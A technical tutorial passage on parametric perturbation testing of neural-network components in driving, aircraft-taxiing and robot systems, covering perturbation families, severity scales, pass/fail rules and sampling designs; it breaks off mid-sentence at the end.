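# Parametric perturbation testing: finding hidden failures in the learned parts of multi-stage systems

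## What the method tests and why average scores miss the failures

Parametric perturbation testing is a method for finding the conditions in which a system with a learned component fails. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. The tester chooses a disturbance the system could meet in the world, such as fog, glare, a noisy sensor or an awkward starting position, and describes it with one or more numbers. The tester then simulates the disturbance at many values of those numbers and records whether the system passes or fails each run. Each simulated disturbance is called a perturbation. Plotting the failures against the numbers shows where the system is weak.

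*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) describes perturbation testing in its field as applying controlled transformations to sensor inputs to emulate difficult conditions. Work on robots and aircraft extends the idea beyond sensor inputs to a robot arm's starting pose, the wording of its instruction, and the time of day in a flight simulator.

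In most of these systems, the output of one stage is the input of the next. One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture. A neural network uses the picture to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and at what angle it points away from it. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft then moves, which changes the next picture. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) uses this requirement as its measure of success. The requirement doesn't specify how accurate the network must be, so a wrong estimate violates it only if it causes the aircraft to move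 too far from the line.

### How a 99% average can hide a total failure

Suppose a developer tests such a network on 10,000 images, of which 100 show a wet runway at dusk. The network gets the other 9,900 right and all 100 of these wrong. Its average accuracy is

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%.

A second network that gets one image in a hundred wrong at random has the same score, but the two behave very differently in a vehicle. A camera taking 20 images a second produces 600 in half a minute of driving. The second network gets about six of them wrong, mostly one at a time, so the controller usually has a correct estimate again a twentieth of a second later. The first network gets all 600 right on a dry afternoon, but on a wet evening it gets them all wrong, and the later stages have no better estimate to steer by.

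The same arithmetic gives the least that an average can guarantee. If overall accuracy is A and a condition makes up a share w of the test data, accuracy within that condition can be as low as

(A − (1 − w)) / w, or zero if this is negative.

If average accuracy A is 99%, a condition that makes up 10% of the data must have at least 90% accuracy, but one that makes up 2% could have only 50%, and one that makes up 1% could have 0%. A high average therefore limits how inaccurate the system can be in common conditions, but hardly limits it in rare ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that rare but safety-critical conditions are hard to collect and often scarce in training and evaluation data, which makes the problem worse.

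Medicine supplied early evidence that this happens in practice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients, and explained that larger subsets can dominate an aggregate score. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reported a model with an accuracy of 0.89 among men with a high body-mass index, but a sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) of only 0.10 ± 0.10. Together with the specificity of 0.95, these figures imply that only about 7% of the group were true cases, so the model could miss nearly all of them and still have high accuracy.

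Robot policies show the effect under deliberate perturbation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of its standard simulated tasks. Its success rate was 92.4% when the testers altered the background textures, but 37.2% when they changed the arm's initial pose. Newer policies have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *RoboSeed* (2026) took a policy with a 96.75% success rate on standard tasks and tested it on 10,030 variants from the same benchmark. The policy's success rate was 80.03% overall, with 94.92% under changed lighting and 60.77% under changed starting states. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so these figures do not establish why one category scores lower than another.

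An average over perturbed runs can also hide a failure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 perturbations at three strengths to seven policies. Overall scores under perturbation differed by 7.71 percentage points between two policies with the same clean success rate, 95.00%. But the overall score of 48.64% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT hid a failure on one type of instruction change. The policy kept only 0.4% of its clean success when the testers inserted a competing, distracting instruction, compared with about two thirds under other changes to the instruction. Fei and colleagues had rewritten the instructions for the same family of policy and found a loss of only 15.6 points, which on its own would have made language seem a minor concern.

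### The test loop

The remedy is to keep the condition attached to the result. Let θ stand for the numbers that describe a perturbation and Θ for the parameter space, the set of all values that the test may use. Write T_θ for the perturbation at the value θ. The test is then a loop:

1. Choose a value θ from Θ. For TaxiNet, θ had six entries: two for the aircraft's starting position on the runway, one for its heading, and one each for cloud type, rain and time of day.
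2. Apply T_θ, either to the simulated world (move the sun) or to the data on their way to the system (blur the picture).
3. Run the whole system. Fremont and colleagues let TaxiNet steer for 30 simulated seconds.
4. Compare the behaviour with a requirement fixed in advance, and record a pass or a failure. Where nobody knows the right answer, a metamorphic relation, a rule linking the outputs for the original and the perturbed input, can take its place.
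5. Store θ with the result, and go back to the first step until the budget runs out. The stored table is the raw material for a map of the failures over Θ.

*PerturbationDrive* (2026), for example, describes software that sits between a driving simulator and a driver-assistance system, intercepts each camera frame, perturbs it and passes it on. The software logs the frames, the control actions and the vehicle's state, and checks for collisions and lane departures. In its simplest mode, it starts each perturbation at low intensity and increases the intensity until the car fails or no higher setting remains.

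Three definitions follow from the loop. Let g(θ) be 1 if the run at θ fails and 0 if it passes. The *failure region* is the set of all θ in Θ with g(θ) = 1. (If a run also involves chance, for example fresh sensor noise each time, g(θ) becomes a probability, and the tester must decide how high it has to be before θ counts as failing.) The *test distribution* q gives the probabilities with which the test draws its values of θ. The *operating distribution* p gives the probabilities with which the same conditions occur when the system is in use. The two failure rates are

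rate in the test = Σ q(θ) g(θ)  and  rate in use = Σ p(θ) g(θ),

with integrals in place of the sums when θ is continuous.

These rates can differ widely. Fremont and colleagues drew the time of day evenly between 6 am and 6 pm. If a taxiing system always failed before 8 am and never afterwards, the test would give a failure rate of 2/12, about 17%. The rate would be 40% at an airport that moves 40% of its aircraft before 8 am, and zero at an airport that opens at 9 am. The failure region is the same in all three cases, so it should be recorded along with the rate so that an engineer can combine it with a new operating distribution later. Conditions outside Θ remain untested whatever the distribution.

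### Three different products

What a tester can claim depends on how they chose the values of θ. One failing run is an *example of failure*. An engineer can replay and study it, and it requires no probabilities, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. A *map of the failures* requires many runs spread over Θ, including passes, and helps an engineer decide what to retrain or when to keep the system switched off. A *bound on the failure rate* requires random draws from a known distribution. The tester uses them to compute a confidence bound, a limit on the true rate that is wrong in at most a stated share of repetitions of the test.

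It is easy to confuse searching for failures with estimating how often they occur. Suppose a search algorithm steers towards trouble and 500 of its 1,000 runs fail. That 50% depends on how the search chose its inputs, so it is a very bad estimate of how often the system fails. It is just as easy to take a low failure rate as evidence that no serious failure exists. A thousand random runs without a failure do support a low rate, but they can all miss a failure region that holds 0.1% of the test distribution, with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That region may contain the one condition that causes a crash, even if the overall failure rate is acceptable.

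Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the field slightly differently. Their three tasks are to find any disturbance that causes a failure, to find the most likely such disturbance, and to estimate the probability of failure. The last two require a model of how likely each disturbance is, which Corso and colleagues say can come from data or expert judgement. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a procedure designed to estimate the probability can complete all three tasks at once, which may save much simulation. The three results are still separate claims, because an error in the likelihood model would make the estimated probability wrong but would not invalidate the failures found.

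### Held-out tests, adversarial attacks and formal proofs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote down three quantities that help to place the method. For a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y, they are:

- ordinary accuracy: P[f(x) = y]
- corruption robustness: the average over corruptions c of P[f(c(x)) = y]
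- adversarial robustness: the minimum of P[f(x + δ) = y] over changes δ smaller than a budget b

Ordinary held-out testing measures average performance on data the developers kept out of training. It covers only the conditions those data contain, in the proportions in which they occur there.

Corruption robustness testing is the method most similar to parametric perturbation testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark, ImageNet-C, from 15 corruptions such as fog and motion blur, each at five severity levels. Its main result is also a mean. The image classifier ResNet-50 had a mean error score of 76.7, on a scale where an older network's errors count as 100, but it scored 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. Parametric perturbation testing skips the averaging and keeps the result for each θ.

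An adversarial attack looks for the worst small change to a given input, typically by adjusting individual pixels to exploit a particular network. The result can be an image that no camera would produce. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found, by contrast, come from time of day, weather and position, and could easily arise on a real runway. Parametric testing can also seek out failures deliberately. A tester may use an optimiser to search Θ for them, and Corso and colleagues call the chooser of disturbances an adversary. But this search varies only a handful of meaningful quantities, whereas an attack can alter every pixel. An attack can therefore expose weaknesses that no setting of fog or rain would reach, including some that a malicious person could exploit.

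Formal verification seeks a stronger guarantee than testing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification problem by a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The tool must either prove that every permitted input gives a permitted output or produce a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the problem remains unresolved. When Θ is continuous, no number of passing test runs can provide such a proof, because there are always untested values between the tested ones.

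Verification is hard to scale. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem, and Corso and colleagues judged that large networks are generally beyond it. Some verification work does cover whole loops, so Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) slightly overstate the case in *SETA* when they say that verification tools analyse isolated networks and offer no help with a chain of several. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on an aircraft-taxiing problem much like TaxiNet's, in which researchers divided the starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and verified a surrogate of the whole loop. For a car with automatic braking, others replaced the camera with a learned image generator and checked every starting state in each cell, along with every image that the generator can render. Such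 a proof covers only the generator's images, and a real camera may produce others. Perturbation testing in a simulator has the same weakness, but it can run the actual system at any size and needs no access to its internals.

### Where the method comes from

The parts of the loop are older than neural networks in cars. Breaking something on purpose and watching what follows comes from fault injection, and drawing uncertain quantities at random comes from Monte Carlo simulation. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) includes both in its study of a NASA flight controller with neural networks that learned during flight. The simulation could disable any of the aircraft's control surfaces individually. The tests varied 11 controller settings, each split into five bins. A full grid would have needed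 5^11 runs, almost 49 million, so the study used a software-testing method to cover every combination of bins for any three settings in 487 runs.

Slightly over half of the runs failed by producing outputs that were not numbers. A learning algorithm searched the results and found that runs almost always failed when one gain was set between 0.54 and 0.60. Outside that range, failures were about as common as successes, so the results showed neither a safe setting nor the cause. Thompson and colleagues then isolated one neural network's code and used a model checker, a formal verification tool, to trace the fault to a value passed unchecked into an exponential function. Limiting that value removed the failures.

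Design of experiments, the branch of statistics about learning the most from few trials, contributed the method for choosing a small set of runs. In *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025) used balanced tables of runs, called orthogonal arrays, to look for conditions in which an unmanned rescue vessel fails to detect a ship in distress. The tables combined 12 parameters, including wave height, visibility and camera resolution. They distinguish the range of conditions in which the vessel is supposed to operate from the range in which it succeeds. A coarse scan finds the gap between the two, and finer scans trace the gap's edge.

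Software testing also led to tools such as DeepTest, which, as Chowdhury and D'Souza recount, added rain and blur to road images to expose failures in self-driving systems. DeepTest and ImageNet-C set the pattern for later work on cameras and laser scanners, first on recorded data and then in simulators where the car has to respond to the results of its own mistakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues have since tested 72 perturbations on a full-size Volkswagen on a public street. Some that had caused only small average errors on recorded data made the steering unstable.

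## Defining the disturbances and what counts as a failure

Before the first run, the tester has to choose a perturbation family and a rule that classifies the behaviour in each run as a pass or a failure. The perturbation family, T_θ, is a set of perturbations of one kind whose strength or form depends on θ. A mistake in the family or the rule can fill the results with failures that don't matter, or hide ones that do.

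### Three ways to describe a disturbance by numbers

The cheapest way is to edit the signal after the sensor has produced it. Treat a camera image as a grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. To simulate sensor noise, the software adds a random number with standard deviation σ to every value and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so θ is just σ. To simulate a lens out of focus, it replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc, and θ is the disc's radius. A common fog overlay adds a random cloudy pattern F and rescales the brightness:

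x̃ = (x + cF) · m / (m + c),

where x is the original image, m its brightest value and c the amount of fog. Nothing in this formula depends on distance, so the overlay fades a car 5 metres ahead as much as one 100 metres ahead. In real fog the far car disappears first.

Testers can take the same shortcut with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates fog and heavy rain by deleting p% of the points at random, with near and far points equally likely to be deleted.

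A physical model puts the distance back in. Lambertenghi and colleagues use a formula derived from the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a medium. A LiDAR point at a distance of d metres survives with probability

P_surv(d) = exp(−αd),

where α sets the severity. With α = 0.01 per metre, a point at 10 metres survives with probability exp(−0.1), or about 90%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

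| α (per metre) | Visibility | Points surviving at 10 m | Points surviving at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 90% | 61% |
| 0.06 | about 50 m | 55% | 5% |

The visibility column shows ln 20 / α, a conversion from *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), with α taken as the attenuation coefficient of real fog. At that distance, exp(−αd) is 1/20, so the last cell shows 5%.

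The difference from uniform deletion is large for distant obstacles. If an obstacle 50 metres away returns 40 points in clear air, the thicker fog leaves two of them on average. Uniformly deleting 45% of the points, which matches the loss in the same fog at 10 metres, leaves 22, and a detector might easily find the obstacle with that many.

The survival formula is a simplification. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), fog weakens the echo from each object by a factor of exp(−2αd), because the light has to cross the fog twice. At α = 0.06 and 50 metres, only about 0.25% of the echo's strength remains. Fog also produces its own echoes. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) applies the same model and replaces an object's point with a false point in the fog whenever the fog's echo is stronger, so the fog adds phantom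 obstacles as well as hiding real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues imitate this by scattering random false points near the car. They simplified for speed. Two detailed snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds to process one scan, while their approximation took 1.6 milliseconds.

The remaining option is to set the scene in a simulator and let the simulated sensors respond. The time of day, cloud type and starting position in the TaxiNet tests are parameters of this kind. Changing the time of day alters the direction and length of every shadow, which an image filter would struggle to imitate. A change in position is even harder to imitate, because an aircraft two metres further left has a different view of the whole runway. Road shape is another such parameter. *PerturbationDrive* builds roads from eight 25-metre segments and varies the angle between segments from 0° to 35° in either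 direction.

Disturbances set through scene parameters are only as realistic as the simulator, and simulating an unusual condition realistically often requires custom-made graphics. An image filter works with any simulator and on recorded data. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing* combined the approaches by building a physical model of LiDAR fog into the driving simulator CARLA. The model produced false points more readily in directions where the sensor faced open space, so the same α produced a different disturbance at a junction than on a narrow street.

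### The PerturbationDrive library

*PerturbationDrive* offers static, dynamic and attention-based image perturbations. The static family changes each camera frame separately. It has 38 members in eight groups:

- noise, including compression artefacts
- blur and loss of focus
- weather, such as snow, fog, and changes in brightness or contrast
- distortions, such as pixelation
- geometric changes to the whole image, such as rotation or shearing
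- graphic patterns, such as black patches or zigzag lines
- changes of colour and tone
- generative changes, in which another neural network redraws the image

The list came from a literature review by Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their search returned 2,943 papers, and they went through these in ranked order until ten in a row added nothing to the list. They then inspected each type by eye and kept 32. The types they rejected included large rotations, which can turn the road upside down and so cause failures that don't need repair, and style transfer, which exaggerated textures and colours until the scene looked unreal.

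The dynamic family of disturbances keeps an effect consistent over time. If a filter instead draws new raindrops at random in every frame, they flicker. A driving system that smooths its decisions over several frames may be unaffected by the flicker, but it might fail if one drop stayed in front of the lane marking for two seconds. The dynamic family has two versions. The overlay version takes a pre-recorded green-screen clip of rain, snow, smoke, glare or birds, makes the green transparent, and lays the matching clip frame over each simulator frame. The particle version gives each drop or flake on the lens a position, a size and a velocity, and updates them with some randomness at every frame. Drops slide and sometimes merge, while flakes fall more slowly and drift further sideways.

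Attention-based perturbations change only selected parts of the image. The software runs Grad-CAM, which scores each pixel by how much the network relied on it. It then builds a mask from the scores, for instance of the top n% of pixels, and applies any static perturbation only inside the mask. The tester can also mask the lowest-scoring pixels, or the same number of random ones. The random mask is a control. If blurring random pixels causes as many failures as blurring the important ones, the location of the blur made no difference. In another version, raindrops first appear on the important regions and then drift away.

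Attention-based perturbations are closer to adversarial attacks than the other families are, because they depend on the network under test. Real rain falls without regard to which pixels a network relies on. A failure under an attention-based perturbation can indicate a weakness, but the perturbation has no obvious probability in the operating distribution, so the failure can't contribute directly to an estimate of the failure rate in use.

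### Severity levels, and why level 3 has no fixed meaning

The habit of using five levels goes back to ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four spare corruption types, including saturation, for developers to use while tuning their models. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of their code, with the numbers behind the levels. For images more than 64 pixels wide, four of the types have these settings:

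| Level | Noise: σ | Defocus: disc radius in pixels | Fog: amount c, and smoothness of the pattern | Saturation: multiply colour by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.5, 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6 | 2.5, 1.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 8 | 2.5, 1.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10 | 3, 1.4 | 20 |

Level 3 of fog is a cloud pattern of strength 2.5, and level 3 of defocus blur is a disc with a radius of 6 pixels. The two scales have no common unit, so if a network works in fog up to level 4 but fails at level 2 of defocus blur, it might be weaker against blur, or the blur scale might start at a harsher point.

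Even within one column, the levels are not equal steps. Between levels 3 and 4, the amount of fog stays the same and only its pattern becomes rougher. Saturation levels 1 and 2 drain colour from an image, while levels 3 to 5 exaggerate it, so a network could fail at level 2 and pass at level 3. The settings also depend on image size. Noise with σ = 0.08 is level 3 for images up to 32 pixels wide, but level 1 for larger images.

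Because the corruptions differ in difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network relative to AlexNet, the older network that sets the scale for their scores:

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c),

where E_s,c is the network's error rate on corruption c at level s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's. This allows a fair comparison between two networks on fog. It doesn't make a level of fog equal to a level of blur, and the sum discards the information about which level caused the errors.

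Later users also found that some levels don't give a usable test. *SwordBench* (2026) applied ImageNet-C to CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Gaussian noise noticeably reduced CLIP's accuracy from level 3, and shot noise from level 4. *SwordBench* left out level 5 because it often hid the object CLIP was supposed to recognise.

*PerturbationDrive* deals with this last problem by using human judgement to set the top of each static scale. Three assessors independently increased the strength of a perturbation until a person could no longer confidently tell from the image how to drive, and they set the threshold by agreement. The maximum strength is just below that threshold, and the software divides the range up to the maximum into five equal steps. The three independent assessors are an improvement on the 2025 version of the library, which relied on its developers' visual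 judgement.

This makes a failure at level 5 easier to interpret, since a person looking at the same picture could still have driven. It also gives the top levels of the static scales a shared meaning, which ImageNet-C lacks. But equal steps in a parameter need not be equal steps in difficulty. If the assessors stopped a fog scale at α = 0.06, five equally spaced levels would be 0.012, 0.024, 0.036, 0.048 and 0.06, with visibilities of about 250, 125, 83, 62 and 50 metres. Moving from level 1 to level 2 reduces visibility by 125 metres, while moving from level 4 to level 5 reduces it by only 12. The steps on a blur scale would follow a different pattern, so the middle levels of the two scales still don't match.

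The human limit doesn't apply to the dynamic family, where the levels set the opacity of the overlay from 0.2 to 1.0 in equal steps. Level 5 means that the rain or smoke is fully visible. Another drawback of the limit is that it ends the scale just before fog becomes too thick for anyone to drive in. Real fog is sometimes that thick, and the scale cannot test whether the system responds correctly by slowing down or stopping.

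Perturbations with the same name, like those at the same level, can differ in how much damage they do. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three LiDAR fog models to the same recording, each at three levels. An object detector kept on average 95% of its clear-weather detections under one model, 88% under another and 77% under their own simplified version. Higher levels also don't always do more damage. The error of their camera-based steering network rose steadily with severity for only 32 of 42 perturbations, and under simulated lightning it peaked at a middle level. A tester who runs only level 5 and finds no failure therefore can't assume that the lower levels are safe.

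A result such as "fails from level 3" is of little use without the parameter value that level 3 stands for. For example, testers can compare "fails when visibility drops below 83 metres" with a weather record. Where no physical unit exists, testers can rank perturbations by how much they harm a reference system, as *PerturbationDrive* does for its search mode, but the ranking may differ for another system.

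### Where the perturbation enters the system

The examples so far act on the scene or on the sensor's output, but exactly where each perturbation enters still matters. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a company blog post about its own testing toolkit, distinguishes perturbations before, during and after image capture. Fog lies between the object and the lens, distortion arises in the lens, and compression happens after capture. If a filter added noise before fog, the fog would hide some of the noise, which can't happen in a real camera.

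A tester can also insert a perturbation between stages. Chowdhury and D'Souza's framework allows this through feature masking, which blanks out part of a network's internal representation, and latent jitter, which adds small random changes to it. For TaxiNet, a simple version would add half a metre to the estimated distance from the centreline before the estimate reaches the controller. This shows how much error the controller can tolerate, without the tester having to find an image that produces the error. But the inserted error may be one that the earlier stage never makes. A controller that can handle a random half-metre error in each frame may still steer the aircraft off the runway if the error stays on the same side for 30 seconds, which a long shadow could cause.

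A third group of perturbations leaves the data intact but changes when they arrive. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) delayed each LiDAR scan in a simulated racing car by 200 milliseconds and dropped scans with a probability of 0.3. When a scan was dropped, the controller received the previous one again. The controller issued 30 commands a second, so the delay meant that each command responded to a scene about six commands old. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 2 metres in that time. If every scan is accurate, a test of the perception stage alone would show nothing wrong.

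Software that edits live data can also spoil a test by taking too long. The delay itself makes the system fail, and the tester wrongly attributes the failure to the simulated disturbance, such as fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore allowed at most 33 milliseconds for a camera perturbation and 200 milliseconds for a LiDAR perturbation in live driving. They excluded the camera fog filter because it took 288 milliseconds on average on the car's computer.

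### Judging a run against known truth

If the correct answer is available, the simplest rule is to compare the system's output with it. A simulator always has the true position of every object. With recorded images, people have usually labelled the originals, and the tester assumes that the labels remain valid after the perturbation because, for example, adding noise doesn't change which objects are in the scene.

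The assumption fails when the perturbation removes or moves what the label describes. At the highest ImageNet-C level, the object may no longer be visible, and a network that then correctly reports no recognisable object is marked wrong. Geometric changes can move the object away from its label. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel, so if the tester rotates the image without rotating the labels, even a perfect network scores badly. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco excluded all geometric perturbations from their segmentation tests for this reason.

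### Metamorphic relations

Often nobody has labelled the data, particularly the data that pass between stages, and the tester uses a metamorphic relation instead. Let x be the original input, x̃ the perturbed one, and f the component under test. The relation is a condition M on these inputs and their outputs,

M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃)) = True,

which should hold whenever the component works correctly. A violation counts as a failure.

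Chowdhury and D'Souza apply such relations to a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle, whose object detector looks for signals, signs and crossings. Suppose x is a clear image and x̃ the same image with fog. They require that

- every object detected in x̃ also appears among the detections in x
- its box overlaps the original box with an intersection over union above 0.9
- its class label stays the same.

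Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels wide shifts sideways by 5 pixels, the ratio is 95/105, or 0.905, and the detector passes. If it shifts by 6 pixels, the ratio is 94/106, or 0.887, and the detector fails. For a distant signal only 20 pixels wide, a shift of just 2 pixels causes a failure (18/22, or 0.82). The same threshold is therefore much stricter for small objects, and some of the recorded failures may be tiny movements that would not affect any later stage.

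The more serious weakness is that the reference is the component's own output, which may be wrong. Consider a classifier with the relation "the label must not change":

| Label on the original | Label on the perturbed image | Result of the test | Is the result fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | pass | yes |
| correct | wrong | failure | yes |
| wrong | the same wrong label | pass | no |
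| wrong | correct | failure | no |

A classifier that gave the same answer to every image would pass any test that checks only whether its answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured consistency separately from accuracy, using sequences of more than 30 slightly changed images. They found that adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, made one network more accurate on corrupted images but less consistent on the slightly changed ones.

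The detector relations also have a gap. They reasonably allow fog to hide objects, but they don't limit how many. A detector that loses every object in the fog returns an empty list of detections, which satisfies all three conditions. Chowdhury and D'Souza's framework also records a fault when a later stage runs on the original image but not on the perturbed one. That would catch a lost speed sign, because a separate classifier reads speed signs, but not a lost object that no later stage handles. A tester could close the gap by requiring the detector to keep a minimum share of its original detections.

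Tolerances can also let serious errors through. For a text-reading system, Chowdhury and D'Souza accepted any output within two single-character edits of the original. That is a sensible allowance for blur on a long shop sign. But under the same rule, a 30 on a speed sign could be read as 80 and still pass, since only one character differs.

### The signed margin to a requirement

A system test can ignore the intermediate outputs and measure the final behaviour against a requirement. For TaxiNet, let y(t) be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres at time t. The signed margin of a run is

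m(θ) = max |y(t)| − 1.5,

with the maximum taken over the whole run. A positive value is the number of metres by which the aircraft exceeded the allowed deviation, and a negative value is the room it had left. The pass/fail record g(θ) from the test loop is then 1 if m(θ) > 0 and 0 otherwise.

The margin shows how close each run came to failing, which a pass/fail record does not. Suppose the limit is 1.5 metres and the aircraft strays by at most 0.4 metres at noon, 1.4 at 5 pm and 1.6 at 6 pm. The margins are −1.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The noon and 5 pm runs both pass, but the margin shows that the 5 pm run nearly failed, so it is worth running more tests around that hour. The margin uses the maximum deviation because a run that averages 0.3 metres over 30 seconds could still reach 2 metres at some moment.

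A margin needs no reference output from a network, but it measures only what the requirement covers. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and never moves has a margin of −1.5, the best possible value. The tester therefore needs a second requirement, such as a minimum distance travelled, and should count a run as a failure if it breaks either one. The line or region from which deviation is measured can also be in the wrong place. Lambertenghi and colleagues drove on a street without lane markings, so they measured sideways deviation from a region built from three ordinary drives. If those drives had all passed too close to the parked cars, a run that repeated the mistake would have scored well.

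Running the system without perturbations, under otherwise identical conditions, is a useful check on any margin. *PerturbationDrive* confirmed that its driving model could complete all ten of its generated roads unperturbed before using those roads to compare perturbations. If the model had already been leaving the road on a sharp bend in clear weather, its failure there in fog would have been wrongly attributed to the fog.

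Passing runs can also differ in ways that a position margin doesn't measure. In the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the car finished its route under two camera perturbations at their highest levels: zigzag lines and histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast of an image. Its steering jitter, the average change from one steering command to the next, was almost five times as high under histogram equalisation as under zigzag lines (13.13 against 2.74). If smooth steering matters for the passengers or the machinery, the tester has to set a limit on jitter too, preferably before seeing the results.

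## Choosing which disturbances to run

Once the parameter space and pass/fail rule are set, the tester has to choose which values of θ to run. There are usually far more combinations worth testing than the tester can run.

### Full grids and what they cost

A full grid divides every parameter into a few levels and runs every combination. Five levels of six parameters give

5^6 = 15,625 runs.

If each run lasts 30 seconds, as in the TaxiNet tests, and the simulator works in real time, the grid takes 130 hours. A seventh parameter with five levels would extend that to 27 days.

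The grid tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it finds any failure at those levels, including one that needs an unusual combination of all six parameters, but it doesn't test values between them. Suppose a system fails only when one parameter, on a scale from 0 to 1, lies between 0.54 and 0.60, a band as narrow as the one Thompson and colleagues found in their flight controller. A grid with levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has no points in that band, so all 15,625 runs pass. Fifty random draws would have only about a 5% chance (0.94^50) of missing it.

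### Covering every pair of levels in 25 runs

Many failures need only one or two unfavourable conditions at once, such as a low sun together with a wet runway. A tester who assumes this can use a pairwise design, a small set of runs in which every level of each parameter appears at least once with every level of each other parameter. If each parameter has five levels, any two parameters have 25 combinations, so the design needs at least 25 runs. For six parameters, 25 runs are enough.

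To build the design, number the levels 0 to 4. Take each of the 25 combinations of two numbers a and b from 0 to 4, and set the six parameters to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For a = 2 and b = 3, the run has the levels 2, 3, 0, 3, 1, 4. The design works because the levels of any two parameters give two equations with exactly one solution for a and b, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one run. The balanced tables that Haugen and colleagues used for their rescue vessel are designs of this type.

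The 25 runs can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of levels, and the runs cover only 25 of them. If the aircraft leaves the runway only with a low sun, a wet surface and a start far to the left, the design has a four-in-five chance of missing the failure. For four conditions, it covers 25 of 625 combinations, or 4%. Thompson and colleagues needed 487 runs because they covered every three-way combination of their 11 settings.

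A failing run in a pairwise design is also hard to interpret, because any of its 15 pairs of levels could be the cause. The tester can narrow down the cause with a few more runs that change one parameter at a time.

### Random draws and evenly spread sequences

With random draws, each run takes a fresh value of every parameter from the test distribution q, so the tester isn't limited to fixed levels and can stop after any number of runs. But random points clump together and leave gaps. With seven random times between 6 am and 6 pm, the longest untested stretch averages about four hours.

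A Halton sequence spreads the points more evenly. The first parameter's value is the run number written in base 2, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. Run 1 becomes 0.1, or 1/2. Run 2 is 10 in base 2, so it becomes 0.01, or 1/4, and run 3 is 11, so it becomes 0.11, or 3/4. On the 12-hour scale, these are noon, 9 am and 3 pm. The next four runs fall in the middle of the four gaps this leaves, so after seven runs no gap is longer than an hour and a half. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the primes. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing toolkit that offers both random and Halton sampling, and reports that Halton sequences were effective for finding failures.

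The more parameters there are, the more runs it takes to spread the values evenly. The fifth and sixth parameters use bases 11 and 13, so the first ten runs give them the values (1/11, 1/13), (2/11, 2/13), up to (10/11, 10/13). All ten points lie on one straight line, so none of these runs can trigger a failure that needs a high value of one parameter and a low value of the other.

### The chance of missing a failure region

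For random draws, the chance of missing a failure region is easy to calculate. Let v be the region's volume, meaning the probability that one draw from the test distribution lands in it. One draw misses with probability 1 − v. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability

(1 − v)^n ≈ exp(−nv).

Suppose the system fails only when four parameters each lie within a particular tenth of their range. If the test draws each parameter uniformly and independently, each draw lands in this failure region with probability v = 0.1^4 = 0.0001. A test with 4,000 draws misses the region with probability exp(−0.4), or about 67%. The tester would then see no failure from this cause and might conclude that the system was safe.

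Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit, which is roughly 3/v:

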